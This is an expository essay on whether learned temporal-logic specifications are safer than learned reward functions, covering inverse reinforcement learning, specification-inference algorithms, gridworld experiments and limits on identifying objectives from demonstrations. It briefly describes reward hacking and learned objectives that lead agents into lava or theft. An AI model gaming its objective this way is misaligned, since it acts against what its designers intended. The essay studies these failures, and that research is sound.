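# Whether learned logical specifications are safer than learned reward functions

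## What is being compared, and what would make one safer

An AI system that acts needs an objective, a standard for judging which behaviour is better. Programmers can write the objective by hand, but they often leave out something that matters, so many researchers have the system infer it from evidence about what people want, usually demonstrations of a task. The inferred objective is normally a reward function, which assigns numbers to behaviour, but it can also be a logical specification, a rule that each course of behaviour satisfies or violates.

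Some researchers in robotics and formal methods (the study of how to prove that computer systems behave as required) think the logical form is safer. Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022) makes the fullest case in his Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Specifications from Demonstrations*. He argues that specifications are immune to certain kinds of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers never intended. He grants that they are "by no means a panacea" and that people will probably still specify the wrong behaviour some of the time.

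### Agents, traces and reward functions

An agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) defines an environment by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the probability of each starting state. For a robot on a tiled floor, the states are its possible positions and the actions are steps north, south, east and west. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. A trace is the complete record of states and actions that results when an agent follows a policy.

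The standard reward function R gives a number to each transition, meaning a state, the action the agent takes there and the state that follows. The agent then maximises the expected value of a discounted sum over the trace:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. It keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With γ at 0.69, a value used again below, a reward ten steps away is worth only about 2.4 per cent of the same reward now.

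A reward function of this kind is Markovian, meaning that the reward depends only on the latest transition and not on what happened before it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the usual way to learn such a function. It assumes that an agent pursues some reward more or less well, and infers that reward from the agent's behaviour.

### Specifications and how to write them

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines a specification as a set of acceptable traces, all of the same fixed length. Any set of traces of that length can be a specification. It can also be written as a function φ, where φ(ξ) = 1 if the trace ξ is in the set and 0 if it is not. An agent with φ as its objective maximises the probability of producing an acceptable trace. A learner infers φ by searching a collection of candidate specifications, called the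 concept class.

Nobody could write out such a set in full, because four actions over 20 steps already give more than a trillion sequences. People therefore describe the set compactly, with an automaton or a formula.

A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, including a start state, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. Some states are accepting, and a trace satisfies the specification if the automaton is in an accepting state when the trace ends. The current state is the automaton's only record of earlier input. Vazquez-Chanlatte gives the example of an automaton that accepts a string of 0s and 1s whenever its sum is even. It needs only two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far".

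Formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the robot is on a red tile". A labelling function (a sensor, a program or a classifier) determines which propositions hold at each step. The connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" combine propositions within a single moment, and temporal operators relate one moment to others. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the most widely used such language in computer science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), it dates to a 1977 paper by Pnueli and has roots in the tense logic that the philosopher Arthur Prior developed from the 1950s. Standard LTL has only forward-looking temporal operators. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use backward-looking ones, each of which has a forward counterpart.

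| Operator | Symbol | When it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always p | □ p | p holds now and at every later step | the pole never falls over |
| eventually p | ◇ p | p holds now or at some later step | the car reaches the hilltop |
| p until q | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | no collision on the way to the goal |
| historically p | H p | p has held at every step so far | the robot has never touched lava |
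| once p | P p | p has held at some step so far | the robot has visited a charger |
| p since q | p S q | q has held at some step so far, and p has held at every step after that | no water since the last drying tile |

The operators nest, and their order changes the meaning. "Eventually always p" describes a pendulum that swings upright and stays there, while "always eventually p" describes a patrol that keeps returning to the same door. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a short formula for each of a series of textbook reinforcement-learning tasks. A taxi task, for instance, becomes "eventually (the passenger is aboard and eventually delivered)".

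Small differences in definition change what a formula permits. "Until" and "since" both require their second part to happen, so an agent that avoids every collision but never reaches the goal fails "no collision until goal". Philosophers tend to define the operators to exclude the present moment, while computer scientists tend to include it, as the table does. Under the philosophers' definition, a robot that lands in lava only on its last step still counts as having "historically" avoided lava.

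### The recharge task

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues illustrate their argument with a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. Yellow tiles are chargers, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry the robot off. The robot must reach a yellow tile and must never touch a red one. If it steps on blue, it must step on brown before it goes to yellow. In their notation, with the connectives written as words:

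H(not red) and P(yellow) and H( if (yellow and P(blue)) then ((not blue) S brown) )

The opening conjuncts mean that the robot has never been on red and has been on yellow at least once. The long one, which covers wetness, means that whenever the robot was on yellow after touching blue, it had since been on brown and had not touched blue again. The robot may get wet and stay wet, as long as it keeps away from the charger while wet.

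The same task can be written as an automaton with five internal states. Each cell below gives the next state when the robot steps on a tile of that colour. Plain tiles don't change the state.

| Current state | Yellow | Red | Blue | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, not recharged (start) | Dry, recharged | Failed | Wet, not recharged | No change |
| Wet, not recharged | Failed | Failed | No change | Dry, not recharged |
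| Dry, recharged (accepting) | No change | Failed | Wet, recharged | No change |
| Wet, recharged (accepting) | Failed | Failed | No change | Dry, recharged |
| Failed | No change | No change | No change | No change |

A natural first attempt to write this task as a reward gives a positive number for stepping on yellow and a large negative number for stepping on red. But a Markovian reward over positions cannot express the water rule, because a step from a plain tile onto a charger is the same transition whether the robot is wet or dry, and so must earn the same number. One can add "is wet" to the state description, which adds a bit of memory by hand, but the form of the reward still matters. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features red, yellow and "is wet", a negative weight on "is wet" punishes the robot for being wet anywhere, even though the task allows it to be wet away from chargers.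 No choice of weights singles out being wet on a charger.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used those three features when they tried to learn a reward from demonstrations. They simplified the task to "recharge and avoid lava" by removing the water and drying tiles from the map, and applied a standard IRL method. At a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximised the learned reward avoided the lava and recharged, but on an almost identical map it entered the lava when maximising the same reward.

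Littman and colleagues observe that reward functions work best when everything at stake can be measured in a common unit, such as time, money or energy, and that it is hard to assign a sensible value to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The formula for the recharge task doesn't require assigning relative values to lava and charging. Whether this is a strength depends on whether people want to make such trade-offs, and for many tasks they do.

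### Differences that get mixed together

A paper that compares a learned specification with a reward function usually changes more than one thing at a time. The specification is logical and depends on history, while the reward function is numerical and Markovian. If the specification does better, either difference could be the reason.

The line between logical specifications and numerical rewards is blurry, since a specification is already a function that returns 1 or 0 for a whole trace. Vazquez-Chanlatte describes specifications as a class of sparse rewards with memory. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) goes further and turns a temporal formula into a real-valued reward through its "robustness degree", which measures how strongly a trace satisfies or violates the formula. Littman and colleagues blend the two in another way, using operators that have a constant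 chance of expiring at each step, much as discounting gives less weight to later rewards.

Logical specifications and reward functions still differ in which rankings of policies they can produce. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective on this basis and found that neither LTL nor Markovian reward can produce every ranking the other can. In an environment without randomness, a Markovian reward can put three deterministic policies in strict order, but an LTL objective cannot, because each policy scores 1 or 0 and two of them must tie. LTL can produce rankings that Markovian reward cannot because a tiny change to a policy can make its chance of satisfying a formula jump, while its expected reward can change only slightly.

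Whether an objective is history-dependent or Markovian is a separate question, and an example from Littman and colleagues shows how much difference memory alone can make. An agent chooses between two routes to a goal. The rough route passes through a bad state for one step. The smooth route avoids bad states, but with probability p the agent slips and stays in a bad state forever. The designers want the agent to maximise its chance of reaching the goal without ever hitting a bad state. The rough route always hits one, so the smooth route is the right choice for every p below 1.

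Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. When p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the agent take the smooth route, but when p is 0.3, no positive penalty does. Staying in a bad state forever adds up to a discounted penalty of 5r, because 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Once p reaches 0.2, the smooth route's expected penalty is therefore at least as large as the rough route's for any positive r. Only a negative penalty, which rewards the agent for bumping into things, would then make it take the smooth route.

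Littman and colleagues repair this with one bit of memory that records whether the agent has visited a bad state, so the reward can treat the first visit differently from later ones. If the reward is 1 only when the agent reaches the goal with the bit still clear, the rough route gets no reward, while the smooth route has a positive expected reward at every p below 1. The repaired objective is still a number that the agent maximises. Reward machines, which are automata that issue rewards according to their current state, give numerical objectives this kind of memory more generally, so a fair comparison has to include them.

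The remaining difference is between learned and hand-written objectives. Temporal logic owes much of its good reputation to engineers who wrote their own formulas and knew what they meant. A formula that an algorithm selected from a large collection has no such intent behind it. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that ethical machines need explicit norms, and that IRL provides no rules or values that people can inspect and change when something goes wrong. Their objection concerns how the system represents its objective, so a learned formula might well address it.

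Their other main objection is to learning itself. They describe a simulated shop in which a trinket is worth 60 to the agent and costs 30, and a caught shoplifter loses 100. Leaving aside a small charge for time spent in the shop, the agent does better by stealing whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30 per cent, and an IRL system that studies such an agent will learn to steal. A system that learned formulas from the same thief would have the same problem, because it would have no reason to infer a rule about paying.

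The natural comparison for a learned specification is a learned reward function, with memory where the task requires it. In practice the comparison is often uneven because, as Subramani and colleagues point out, many existing reward-learning methods assume a Markovian objective, so the learned model maps each transition to a number. An advantage over those methods matters to anyone choosing among today's tools, but it is weaker evidence that the logical form itself helps.

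### Six tests and an argument

Here, one learned objective is safer than another if an agent pursuing it is less likely to act against what people intended, or does less damage when it does. This is hard to measure directly, so advocates tend to cite properties that should make an objective safer. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues say that specifications express temporal dependencies naturally, can be composed, and allow the use of formal methods for planning and verification. Ho, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, in *Learning and Teaching Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, want a format that people and machines can compose, learn and communicate, and that still works when the environment changes. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) gives interpretability, verification and the synthesis of controllers as the reasons to learn specifications.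 None of these lists covers what happens when the learned objective is wrong.

With that entry added, the case for specifications depends on six questions. Each is followed by the answer that an advocate needs to be true.

1. Can an objective of this form express the intention? A specification can, including the parts that depend on history, and the reward functions that systems usually learn often cannot.
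2. Do the data single out the intended objective? Demonstrations and labels pick out the right specification at least as reliably as they pick out the right reward function.
3. Do learned parts combine correctly? Specifications that a system learned separately join into the specification of the whole task, and separately learned rewards do not reliably do so.
4. Can people spot errors? Someone who reads a learned specification will notice mistakes that would go unseen in a learned reward function.
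5. Can anyone check satisfaction? Software can establish whether a policy satisfies a specification, or how probably, and a reward function offers no equally clear standard to check against.
6. How much harm do the remaining errors do once an agent optimises the objective? A wrong specification does less than a wrong reward function.

If all six premises hold, learned specifications are safer. Some premises are less secure than others, and some of the doubts come from advocates of learned specifications. On expression, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that a yes-or-no objective cannot encode "run as fast as possible". They reply that one can often recast such a goal. If the agent is told to win a race, and every extra step carries some risk of losing, it will run as fast as it can anyway. This works when slowness endangers a definite outcome, but not when someone simply prefers finishing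 in ten minutes to finishing in twelve.

Advocates give the least attention in their lists to the premise about data. "Learnable" is a weaker property, since an algorithm may quickly return a formula that isn't the one the demonstrator had in mind. On readability, Vazquez-Chanlatte notes that even domain experts find it hard to express their intentions as formal specifications. A good part of his thesis is about teaching people a specification through well-chosen demonstrations, because the formal description can be hard to understand.

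It can also be hard to check whether an agent satisfies a formula. Littman and colleagues consider the formula "always good" where each action keeps the agent in a good state with some fixed probability per step. If that probability is exactly 1, the agent is certain to satisfy the formula. If it is 0.999, the agent will eventually leave the good state, so its chance of satisfying the formula is zero. No fixed number of trials can guarantee telling the two cases apart, so they call plain LTL "too unforgiving" for a learning agent. Limiting the trace length removes this difficulty, because over 20 steps a probability of 0.999 per step gives about a 98 per cent chance of success.

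The failure of any one premise weakens the conclusion but doesn't reverse it. For example, if people turn out to be very bad at reading learned formulas, the advocate loses one reason for preferring them. But people may be no better at reading reward functions, and the other five reasons are unaffected. To reverse the conclusion, a critic would have to show that reward functions do better on some tests, and by enough to outweigh the tests on which they do worse.

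The premises also depend on one another, so the failure of one can undermine more than one sixth of the case. Checking is the clearest example, because the software compares the policy with the specification that the system learned, so its verdict is only as good as that specification. Suppose the recharge robot learns the lava rule and the charging rule but misses the one about water. A verifier can correctly prove that the robot's policy satisfies everything it learned, but the robot may still drive onto the charger while wet.

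## How a logical specification is inferred from demonstrations

Demonstrations never fit just one objective. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. IRL therefore needs a way to choose among the rewards that fit, and maximum-entropy IRL is a popular method. The designers pick features of behaviour, such as the number of steps on red tiles, and the learner measures their averages over the demonstrations. Many probability distributions over traces share those averages, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond the averages. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and traces with a higher total reward are exponentially more likely under that distribution. The learner adjusts the weights until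 the predicted averages match the observed ones.

### From rewards to rules

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues keep this model but use a single feature, which is whether the trace satisfies a candidate specification φ. The average of that feature is the demonstrator's satisfaction rate, p. Let w(ξ) be the product of the environment's transition probabilities along the trace ξ. The maximum-entropy distribution is then

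Pr(ξ) = w(ξ) · exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z

where λ sets how strongly the demonstrator leans towards satisfying traces and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. In ordinary IRL a computer has to search for the weights. Here φ(ξ) is always 1 or 0, so a few lines of algebra are enough. Let W be the sum of w(ξ) over all traces that satisfy φ, and V the sum over all traces that violate it.

1. The probabilities sum to 1, so Z = exp(λ)·W + V.
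2. The satisfying traces have a total probability of p, so pZ = exp(λ)·W.
3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (1 − p)Z = V.
4. A satisfying trace therefore has probability w(ξ)·p/W, and a violating trace has probability w(ξ)·(1 − p)/V.

The random satisfaction rate, q, is the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy φ. It equals W/(W + V), because random actions produce each trace with probability r(ξ) = w(ξ)/(W + V). Substituting these into step 4 gives

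Pr(ξ) = r(ξ) · p/q if ξ satisfies φ

Pr(ξ) = r(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) if ξ violates φ

For example, if random actions complete a task 10 per cent of the time and the demonstrator completes it 90 per cent of the time, each successful trace is nine times as likely under the demonstrator as under random actions, and each failed trace is one ninth as likely.

Now suppose there are n independent demonstrations and k of them satisfy φ. The learner multiplies their probabilities together. The r(ξ) terms are the same for every candidate, so they drop out of any comparison. The learner doesn't know p, so it uses the observed share k/n. What remains is the candidate's weight:

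weight = (p/q)^k · ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^(n − k)

The logarithm of this weight is the candidate's score:

score = n · [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability p to one that does so with probability q. So a specification scores well when the demonstrator satisfies it at a rate far from chance.

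The formula alone gives "never touch lava" and "touch lava at least once" the same score, because negating a rule replaces p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues break the tie by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as random, so they give zero weight to any candidate with p below q. All other candidates start out equally probable.

### An example with five demonstrations

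If all five demonstrations satisfy a rule, p is 1 and the weight is q⁻⁵. The rule "anything goes" has a random rate of 1, so its weight is 1. The table gives the weights for a loose rule, which random actions satisfy half the time, and a tight rule, which they satisfy a tenth of the time.

| Demonstrations that satisfy the rule | Weight if the random rate is 0.5 | Weight if the random rate is 0.1 |
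|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 2.6 | 910 |
| 3 of 5 | 1.1 | 43 |
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 1 of 5 | 0 | 1.2 |

Tight rules get high weights because satisfying them by accident is unlikely. Someone acting at random has a 1 in 32 chance of satisfying the loose rule five times in a row, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing the same with the tight rule.

The same reasoning explains why a tight rule can still outweigh a loose one after some failures. One failure cuts the tight rule's weight from 100,000 to about 910, still 28 times the weight of the loose rule with no failures. Four successes at something hard are better evidence of intent than five at something easy. However, the score depends only on how many demonstrations break the rule, so a slip lowers it as much as a deliberate exception does.

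The score does not penalise a rule for being too restrictive. If the concept class allowed it, the highest-scoring rule could be one that accepts only the five demonstrations. The inferred rule therefore depends heavily on the choice of concept class.

### Searching the candidates

IRL can often improve a reward in small steps, because a slight change to the weights slightly changes the fit. Formulas can't be adjusted gradually in the same way. Finding a formula's random rate also takes much more computation than checking whether five traces satisfy the formula, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues designed a search that computes as few random rates as possible.

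The learner uses the fact that some rules imply others. Every trace that satisfies "recharge and avoid lava" also satisfies "recharge", so random actions satisfy the first rule no more often than the second. If both rules fit the same demonstrations, the one that random actions satisfy less often scores at least as well. (The paper prints the inequality for this step backwards, but its proof has it right.) The learner can therefore skip "recharge" without computing how often random actions satisfy it.

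The full search arranges the candidates in a diagram with arrows from each rule to the looser rules it implies. It starts at the rule that no trace satisfies and follows the arrows towards the rule that every trace satisfies. It computes a candidate's random rate only if the candidate fits more demonstrations than every rule immediately before it. If one of those rules fits just as many, that rule is at least as tight, so the search skips the calculation.

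### The gridworld experiment

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tried this on the recharge task. The robot already had the formula for "recharge and avoid lava", and five demonstrations were meant to convey the missing rule about drying off. Each candidate joined the known formula to one extra formula from a small grammar. The extra formula began with "historically" or "once", followed by either one condition or an "if … then" between two conditions. Each condition mentioned one or two tile colours. After the researchers removed those that no trace could satisfy, 930 candidates remained, including odd ones such as a rule that the robot must be wet before it enters lava.

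The search took about 95 seconds and computed 172 random rates, about 18 per cent of the number a brute-force search would need. It returned the intended drying rule, exactly as it appears in the recharge formula above.

The grammar as printed can't produce that wording because it doesn't allow "once" inside a condition. It can produce an equivalent formula, H( if ((not brown) S blue) then not yellow ), which means the robot is never on a charger while wet.

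The result shows that the score can be used to pick the right rule from several hundred candidates when the right rule is among them. It comes from one run in one gridworld, with a concept class the researchers designed for the experiment and a robot that already knew the other two parts of the task. It gives no estimate of how often the method would succeed elsewhere.

### When the demonstrator can slip

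The derivation above assigns a probability to each whole trace, including the parts that the environment determines. It therefore implies that a demonstrator with a large λ gets more favorable random outcomes as well as choosing better actions, as if it could foresee those outcomes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that the model is sound only if the environment has no randomness or the agent fixes all its actions in advance.

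They replace maximum entropy with maximum causal entropy, which lets each action depend on the past but not on the future. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the trace:

1. A finished trace has value θ if it satisfies the specification and 0 if it does not.
2. Where the environment moves, the value is the average over the possible outcomes.
3. Where the agent moves, the value V is ln Σ exp(Q), where Q is the value of each available action. This is a softened version of taking the best action.
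4. The agent takes each action with probability exp(Q − V).

A larger θ makes the agent more reliable, and the learner tunes θ until the predicted satisfaction rate matches the demonstrator's.

The naive way to do this is to work through every possible history. With four actions, two possible outcomes per action and ten steps, there are more than a billion histories. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid this by using a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no choices that merges identical branches and drops choices that make no difference. For a given environment and automaton, the diagram's size grows at most linearly with the length of the trace. The diagram for the whole recharge task had 577 nodes.

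In their main test, the robot had ten steps to complete the recharge task and slipped to the left with probability 1/32 at each step. The learner received six demonstrations, one of which failed because the robot kept slipping and couldn't dry off in time. Nobody told the learner which one had failed. This form of the method doesn't search for candidate specifications, so the researchers supplied them. The table gives each candidate's log likelihood relative to "anything goes", so a positive number means the candidate explains the demonstrations better than random behaviour does.

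| Candidate | Relative log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The full task scores 12 higher than the runner-up, which makes the demonstrations about 160,000 times as likely. The rows for single rules show that "avoid lava" and "don't recharge while wet" each explain the demonstrations worse than random behaviour does, even though both belong to the right answer. A learner that scored the rules one at a time and kept the good ones would have discarded both. This is a problem for learning the parts of a task separately.

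Another test used a single demonstration, in which the robot failed because the wind blew it off course. The causal model still rated the intended task more than three times as likely as "avoid lava", "recharge" or "anything goes". The older model ranked the intended task last. The older model distinguishes failed traces only by their probability under random actions, whereas the causal model accounts for what the agent was trying to do when it slipped.

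### Searching without a list

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia left open where the candidates should come from. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that searches among all finite automata over a given set of tile colours. There are infinitely many, so the algorithm needs a way to pick out promising ones to try.

The algorithm generates its own labelled examples. Suppose its current guess is "avoid lava and recharge", and the demonstrator slips into water and then makes a detour to a drying tile. Under that guess the detour is surprising, because a direct route to the charger was available. The algorithm tentatively labels the direct route unacceptable, adds it to a list of labelled traces, and searches for small automata that agree with the list. One of the simplest tracks whether the robot is wet.

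In each round, the algorithm samples an automaton that agrees with the current labels, uses a maximum-causal-entropy planner to predict how an agent would act if that automaton were its objective, and finds a trace whose label, if flipped, should make the demonstrations less surprising. It searches for an automaton that minimises the size of its own description plus the total surprise of the demonstrations, where the surprise of a demonstration is minus the logarithm of its probability. Unlike the original score, this one favours simple rules, because it includes the description size. To avoid getting stuck, the algorithm sometimes accepts a worse automaton, and every ten rounds it returns to one of the best it has found.

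The researchers ran two experiments on an 8-by-8 grid. In the first, the learner was given prior knowledge about lava and charging and a single unfinished demonstration, and it found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In the second, it was given two complete demonstrations and no prior knowledge of the task. Both times it learned that the robot must dry off after touching water before it goes to a charger, and in the second it also learned that touching lava means permanent failure. The learner found better automata faster than two simpler searches, one that listed automata in order of size and one that chose at random where to branch off from the demonstrations.

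Neither learned automaton matched the intended one exactly. Some of the differences concerned what the robot could do late in a trace, and the alternatives could not be told apart on that map within the planner's 15 steps. Several automata had the same score. Agents that followed them would behave the same way on that map, but might behave differently on another.

### Filling in templates

The methods so far need a model of how the environment responds to actions. Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, do without one by limiting the formulas instead. Every candidate is a conjunction of up to three types of clause:

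- something must always hold, such as staying out of a no-fly zone
- a subtask must eventually be complete, if the conditions for it are met
- one subtask must come before another.

The designers supply the atomic propositions, the labelling function and the list of possible subtasks, so the learner only chooses which clauses to include. It starts from a prior probability for each formula, under which each possible "always" clause has an 80 per cent chance of inclusion. For the ordering clauses, the designers choose between priors that assume a single fixed sequence, several independent sequences, or a branching structure.

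The learner then uses the demonstrations to update these probabilities. In the main version, each demonstration that satisfies a formula with N clauses multiplies the formula's weight by 2 to the power N. Shah and colleagues adapt this from the "size principle" in psychology, under which each example that fits raises the probability of a narrow hypothesis more than that of a broad one. The factor is the maximum-entropy weight for a fully satisfied rule, with a guess of one half per clause in place of the random satisfaction rate. With five demonstrations, one more clause that all of them satisfy multiplies the weight by 32, as for the loose rule above.

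This guess saves a lot of computation, but it gives every clause equal credit. A clause requiring the agent to stay out of a zone on the far side of the map, which almost any behaviour would satisfy, counts as much as one requiring it to complete a difficult subtask. A demonstration that breaks the formula contributes a small fixed factor, which the researchers chose so that one failure cancels four successes.

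The method outputs a probability distribution over formulas, estimated from 10,000 random samples, which shows how uncertain the inference is. Shah and colleagues report over 90 per cent similarity to the true specification in a simulated navigation task and in setting a real dinner table. They measure similarity as the number of clauses the learned and true formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. A learner that recovers nine of ten clauses and adds no others scores 90 per cent, even if the missing clause is the one that prevents the robot from hitting someone. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) extends the method to learn from unacceptable examples as well as acceptable ones, and applies it to judging whether military flying exercises met their objectives.

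### Counting violations

*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses a "violation cost" to measure how badly a trace violates a formula. A yes-or-no test of the rule "always p" would not distinguish a trace in which p fails once from one in which p never holds. The violation cost is the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete for the rest of the trace to satisfy the formula, with later steps discounted. A good formula has a much lower violation cost for the demonstrator than for an agent acting at random.

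The learner needs a full model of the environment. It searches LTL formulas that begin with "always", using genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the better candidates. Candidates are judged on how well they explain the demonstrations and how short they are. The learner returns every formula that no other candidate beats on both criteria, and the designers choose among them.

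The researchers compared two ways to calculate the cost. One uses only the states that occurred, and the other also uses the demonstrator's actions to estimate what the demonstrator was attempting. In their first test, the agent's goal was "always good", but its only useful action, "try", reached the good state just 1 per cent of the time. Using states alone, the learner returned "always false", a rule that nothing can satisfy, in 18 of 20 runs. When it also used actions, it found "always good" in all 20. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's wind example also shows that a learner has to separate what the demonstrator attempted from what happened.

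The second test used a vacuum-cleaning robot with 77 states and five actions. The demonstrator's formula was roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean", but in every run the learner returned "always clean" and "always eventually clean" instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz say these are arguably better descriptions, because they are shorter and generate identical behaviour in that room. However, the formulas are not equivalent, and the learner chose between them by length and fit, with no information about which one the demonstrator intended.

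A search with the action-based cost took about nine hours on average in this small domain, and the researchers consider the method intractable for much larger ones. They also say IRL may easily recover a suitable reward function for both tests, and would probably be faster.

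## How far demonstrations settle the objective

More demonstrations in the same room would not have helped Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum-cleaning learner identify the demonstrator's formula, because that formula and the ones the learner returned call for the same behaviour there. Reward learners have this problem too. A comparison of logical specifications and reward functions therefore depends on which candidate objectives the demonstrations fail to distinguish, and whether the agent would later act differently under them.

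### What stays open about a reward

Even a learner that knows exactly what an optimal demonstrator does in every state can't determine the reward function from that behavior alone. Doubling every reward doubles the total for every trace, so the best policy stays the best. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as all traces have the same length.

A less obvious change is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential (states that end the task must get 0), and replace R with

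R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trace, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, and the later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't affect it because it depends only on where the trace starts. The recharge robot's learned reward could therefore include a bonus for each step towards the lava and a compensating penalty for each step away without changing the robot's behaviour.

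*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what remains undetermined about the reward function when a learner has unlimited data of various kinds. The table gives some of the results, ignoring states the agent can never reach.

| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| The full policy of an optimal demonstrator | Everything except which actions are optimal in each state |
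| The full policy of a demonstrator who errs at random in a known way | Potential shaping, and how reward divides among an action's possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons between pieces of traces | Only the rewards for impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons between pieces of traces | The same, plus scale, and in some environments any change that keeps the rewards in order and leaves zeros at zero |

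Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. If people choose the worse of two traces more often when the traces are close in value, the error rate shows how close they are. This works only if the errors follow the formula that the learner assumes.

Demonstrations can't show how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes. Suppose a step north succeeds 31 times in 32 and otherwise slips into lava. Subtracting 1 from the reward for succeeding and adding 31 to the reward for slipping leaves the step's average reward unchanged. The demonstrator chooses the step but not the outcome, so its behaviour can't show whether the slip is penalised or rewarded.

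Skalse and colleagues point out that most of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent optimises the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. In other environments, the ambiguity can cause problems. For example, on a floor where the same step slips half the time, the altered reward adds 15 to the step's average value, and the robot may go north to reach the lava. Demonstrations also leave the reward unsettled in states that an optimal demonstrator never visits, where it can take almost any value that doesn't lead the agent to go there.

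To learn a reward machine, a learner must recover an automaton as well as numbers. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, assume that the learner knows how an optimal agent acts in each state after each possible sequence of propositions, up to some length. If that length is great enough, their algorithm recovers the machine, except for differences that no such data could reveal. The required length is finite and depends on the number of states in the environment and an upper limit on the number of states in the machine. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) extends the search to the labelling function, which the learner must now infer along with the machine. Rewards that depend on past events can therefore be learned from behaviour, but the 2025 theorem requires far more knowledge of the optimal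 policy than five demonstrations provide.

### What stays open about a specification

A robot that chooses between two actions at each of six steps in a deterministic environment has 64 possible traces. If five of them are demonstrated, and all five are acceptable, every set of acceptable traces that contains those five fits the data. Each of the other 59 traces can be in the set or out of it, which leaves 2⁵⁹ candidate sets, or about 576 quadrillion. Exactly half of the candidates include any given trace that nobody demonstrated. Demonstrating a sixth trace halves the number of candidates but gives no information about the remaining 58 traces.

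The logical form removes some of the ambiguity in rewards. A specification returns only 1 or 0, so doubling it or adding potentials produces something that is no longer a specification. The learner can therefore estimate the demonstrator's reliability separately, whereas in a reward it is mixed up with scale. The logical form also removes most of the freedom to divide value among outcomes, because values of 1 and 0 can't make a 1-in-32 chance count as much as a 31-in-32 chance. That freedom remains where the probabilities balance. For example, if the last step of a trace lands left or right with equal probability, the demonstrator's choices can't show which landing was acceptable.

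A reward's scale and shaping never change which policies are optimal, in any environment, so resolving ambiguity about them does nothing for an agent with a single objective. Scale does matter when someone adds two learned rewards together. Determining the value of each outcome is more useful, since an error there can change behaviour when the probabilities of the outcomes change.

The remaining ambiguity can be serious. If nobody gets wet in any demonstration of the recharge task, "never get wet" and "dry before recharging" both fit every demonstration. On a map where water surrounds the charger and there is a drying tile on the far side of the water, the first rule forbids the task and the second permits it. The second rule is dangerous if the water conceals an electrical hazard that the drying tile doesn't remove.

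In their paper on searching among automata, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe a fundamental limitation of demonstrations. If two tasks lead to very similar policies in a given environment, a learner needs strong prior assumptions or outside information to distinguish them. For example, demonstrations on a map without lava can't show a learner that lava is forbidden.

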